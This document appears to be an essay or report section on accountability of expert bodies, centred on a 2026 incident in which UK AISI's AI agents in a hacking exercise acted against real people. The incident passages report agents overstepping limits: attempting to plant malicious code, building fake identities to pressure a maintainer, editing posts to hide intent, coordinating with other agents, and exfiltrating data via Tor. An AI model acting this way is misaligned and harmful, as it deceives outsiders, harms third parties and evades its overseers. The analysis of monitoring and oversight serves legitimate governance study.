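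In 2016, a Wisconsin court tried to limit how much judges relied on a commercial program that estimated whether an offender would commit another crime. Judges could see the estimate, but only with written warnings, and it could not be the deciding factor in a sentence. The developer kept the program's workings secret. Later research, which Rost cites, found that the program predicted no better than untrained volunteers with minimal information. Judges could not have learned this from the warnings, and nobody can easily see how much a judge who read the estimate relied on it.

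Successful bodies also tend to outgrow their mandates. Rost gives three ways this could happen to a superintelligent authority, which apply to human ones too: legislators give more work to a body that does well, the body exceeds its powers in an emergency and legislators approve afterwards, or the limits of its mandate were vague from the start. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do more to support Britain's private evaluators, but they would keep it from funding research or leading the public sector's use of AI because its technical staff are already scarce.

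### AISI's agents attack real people

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven AI models. Each agent had to break into a simulated network. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to test the limits of what the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

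In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

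This went on from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI published its report on 4 August. Its staff admitted that they had set up some tasks wrongly, so that agents believed there was no legitimate solution, and that they had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live. They had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

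Some of the outsiders' tools would have had a better chance than others of catching this beforehand:

| Tool | What it would have required | Would it have helped before July? |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | AISI explains why agents need open internet access | Perhaps, if a security specialist had read them |
| Duty to answer | Somebody objects first | Unlikely, since other evaluators did the same |
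| Scored predictions | AISI estimates how often agents will act against outsiders | Only after the first bad runs |
| Staff dissent | A tester doubts the set-up | Possibly |
| Court review | A legal decision to challenge | No |
| Audit | Someone compares AISI's different kinds of test | Probably, because all its other tests had tighter network controls |
| Expiry date | AISI renews its decision on internet access for each new generation of models | Probably |
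| Narrow mandate | A minister decides how much risk strangers should bear | Only if AISI had told the minister about the risk |

The last row matters because the risk fell on people who had not agreed to it. AISI's staff weighed a more realistic test against possible harm to outsiders and decided the risk was acceptable. That decision was partly a value judgement, even though it looked like a technical setting.

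Narayan told Parliament in September that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented this and similar incidents at AI companies. In its report, AISI called itself a capable organisation with strong safety practices and said its open internet access was common in the field. Both statements may be true if the whole field was behind on security. An MP could have noticed the tension and asked AISI which existing practices it had not followed.

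### Who could judge the decision to resume

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and set three conditions for restarting them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and better-designed evaluations. On 1 October it announced that it had made these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI itself wrote the conditions and judged that it had met them.

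The NCSC is probably the most competent outside judge of the security changes. But its staff helped make them, so they would be assessing their own advice. Their expertise is in computer security, and they may know less about how an AI agent behaves when given an impossible task.

AISI said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and that it was still working out the scope. METR understands agents as well as anyone outside the developers. But it was also checking its own evaluations for the same behaviour, and METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. A reviewer from the same small field could share AISI's assumptions about what is normal, and might hesitate to condemn a practice it had used itself.

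Anthropic had the relevant expertise and knew the model. On 23 October it published an analysis alongside AISI's second investigation (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) as having gone beyond what AISI intended. Anthropic gains if readers blame the test and AISI gains if they blame the model, so any point either makes against itself deserves extra weight. But Anthropic was investigating why its model misbehaved, not whether AISI was ready to resume.

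Parliament's scrutiny of AISI came late. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that when AISI finally answered the Commons committee's request for a meeting, it offered a date in a recess, when MPs would be away. AISI gave evidence on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). By then, AISI had announced that most testing could resume.

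No single outsider was both competent and independent, but a government could have split the question into parts. A layperson can see whether the new controls work. A security firm with no part in the changes could have an agent try to reach a forbidden address, and MPs could watch whether the system blocked it and how long that took, which in July was up to three days.

Outsiders can also ask how many clean runs AISI has had. If Mythos 5 still misbehaved in 21% of runs, 13 clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so as few as 13 runs can show that something has improved. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 goes wrong would take about 3,000 clean runs. The runs would also have to be independent, which they weren't in July, when agents used what earlier agents had left behind. The count would have to start again for a more capable model.

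A minister should decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Stopping the tests is also risky, because governments would know less about what new models can do to their hospitals and power grids. The minister would need AISI's estimate of both risks, but would be free to disagree with AISI about which is worse.

### Do the checks fail together?

Rost argues that when one check on an expert body fails, the others usually still work. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target, and appoint someone else next time, and their own economists know enough to help. Rost thinks these checks would all weaken at once if the authority were far more intelligent than its overseers. People could not follow its reasons, evaluate its answers, or contest its decisions, because all three require understanding what it is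 doing.

Checks can miss far more mistakes when they all depend on overseers understanding the system. Suppose three checks each catch a given mistake half the time. If they are independent, the mistake gets past all three in 12.5% of cases. If all three work when overseers understand the system and fail when they don't, it gets past them in 50% of cases. A fourth check that also depends on understanding would leave that figure at 50%, but an independent one that works half the time would cut it to 25%.

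Rost also expects the pattern wherever the gap between a system and its overseers widens faster than tools for interpreting the system can close it, and says these problems are not only future ones. One could object that a superintelligent ruler was bound to fail the paper's standards because they come from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing bodies get mixed results on the same standards, and that central banks largely pass on accountability.

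The FDA does not fit the argument well. Its advisers understood aducanumab's trials and stated their view clearly, but the check failed because the agency could approve the drug on another ground. Committees have since reviewed fewer drugs because the FDA asks them less often. More expertise on the committees would not have fixed either problem.

The dispute over METR's report is a better example of checks failing together, but the common cause is different. The same redactions stop MPs from examining the reasons, testing the answers or commissioning an audit of the evidence. With a good adviser, MPs might understand the evidence well enough if they could see it. Checks can therefore fail together because one company controls the information, well before anyone builds a machine too clever for people to follow.

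AISI's incident is the most encouraging case. The staff who understood the models best had designed the test and missed the danger. An alert about unusual network traffic caught it, and a maintainer who distrusted a piece of code stopped the worst attack. Neither check required understanding why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, but both depended on the model making visible mistakes. AISI's own report warns that the margin was sometimes narrow, and a more capable agent might have avoided Tor and written more convincing code.

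Ministers can use expiry dates and control over budgets and appointments even if a body's work is secret and they don't understand it, since they can always decline to renew something. But a minister who can't tell good work from bad may use these powers badly. AISI found its own error, published it within a week and listed its own faults. If a minister had responded by cutting its budget, the next institute to find agents attacking strangers would have had a reason to keep quiet.
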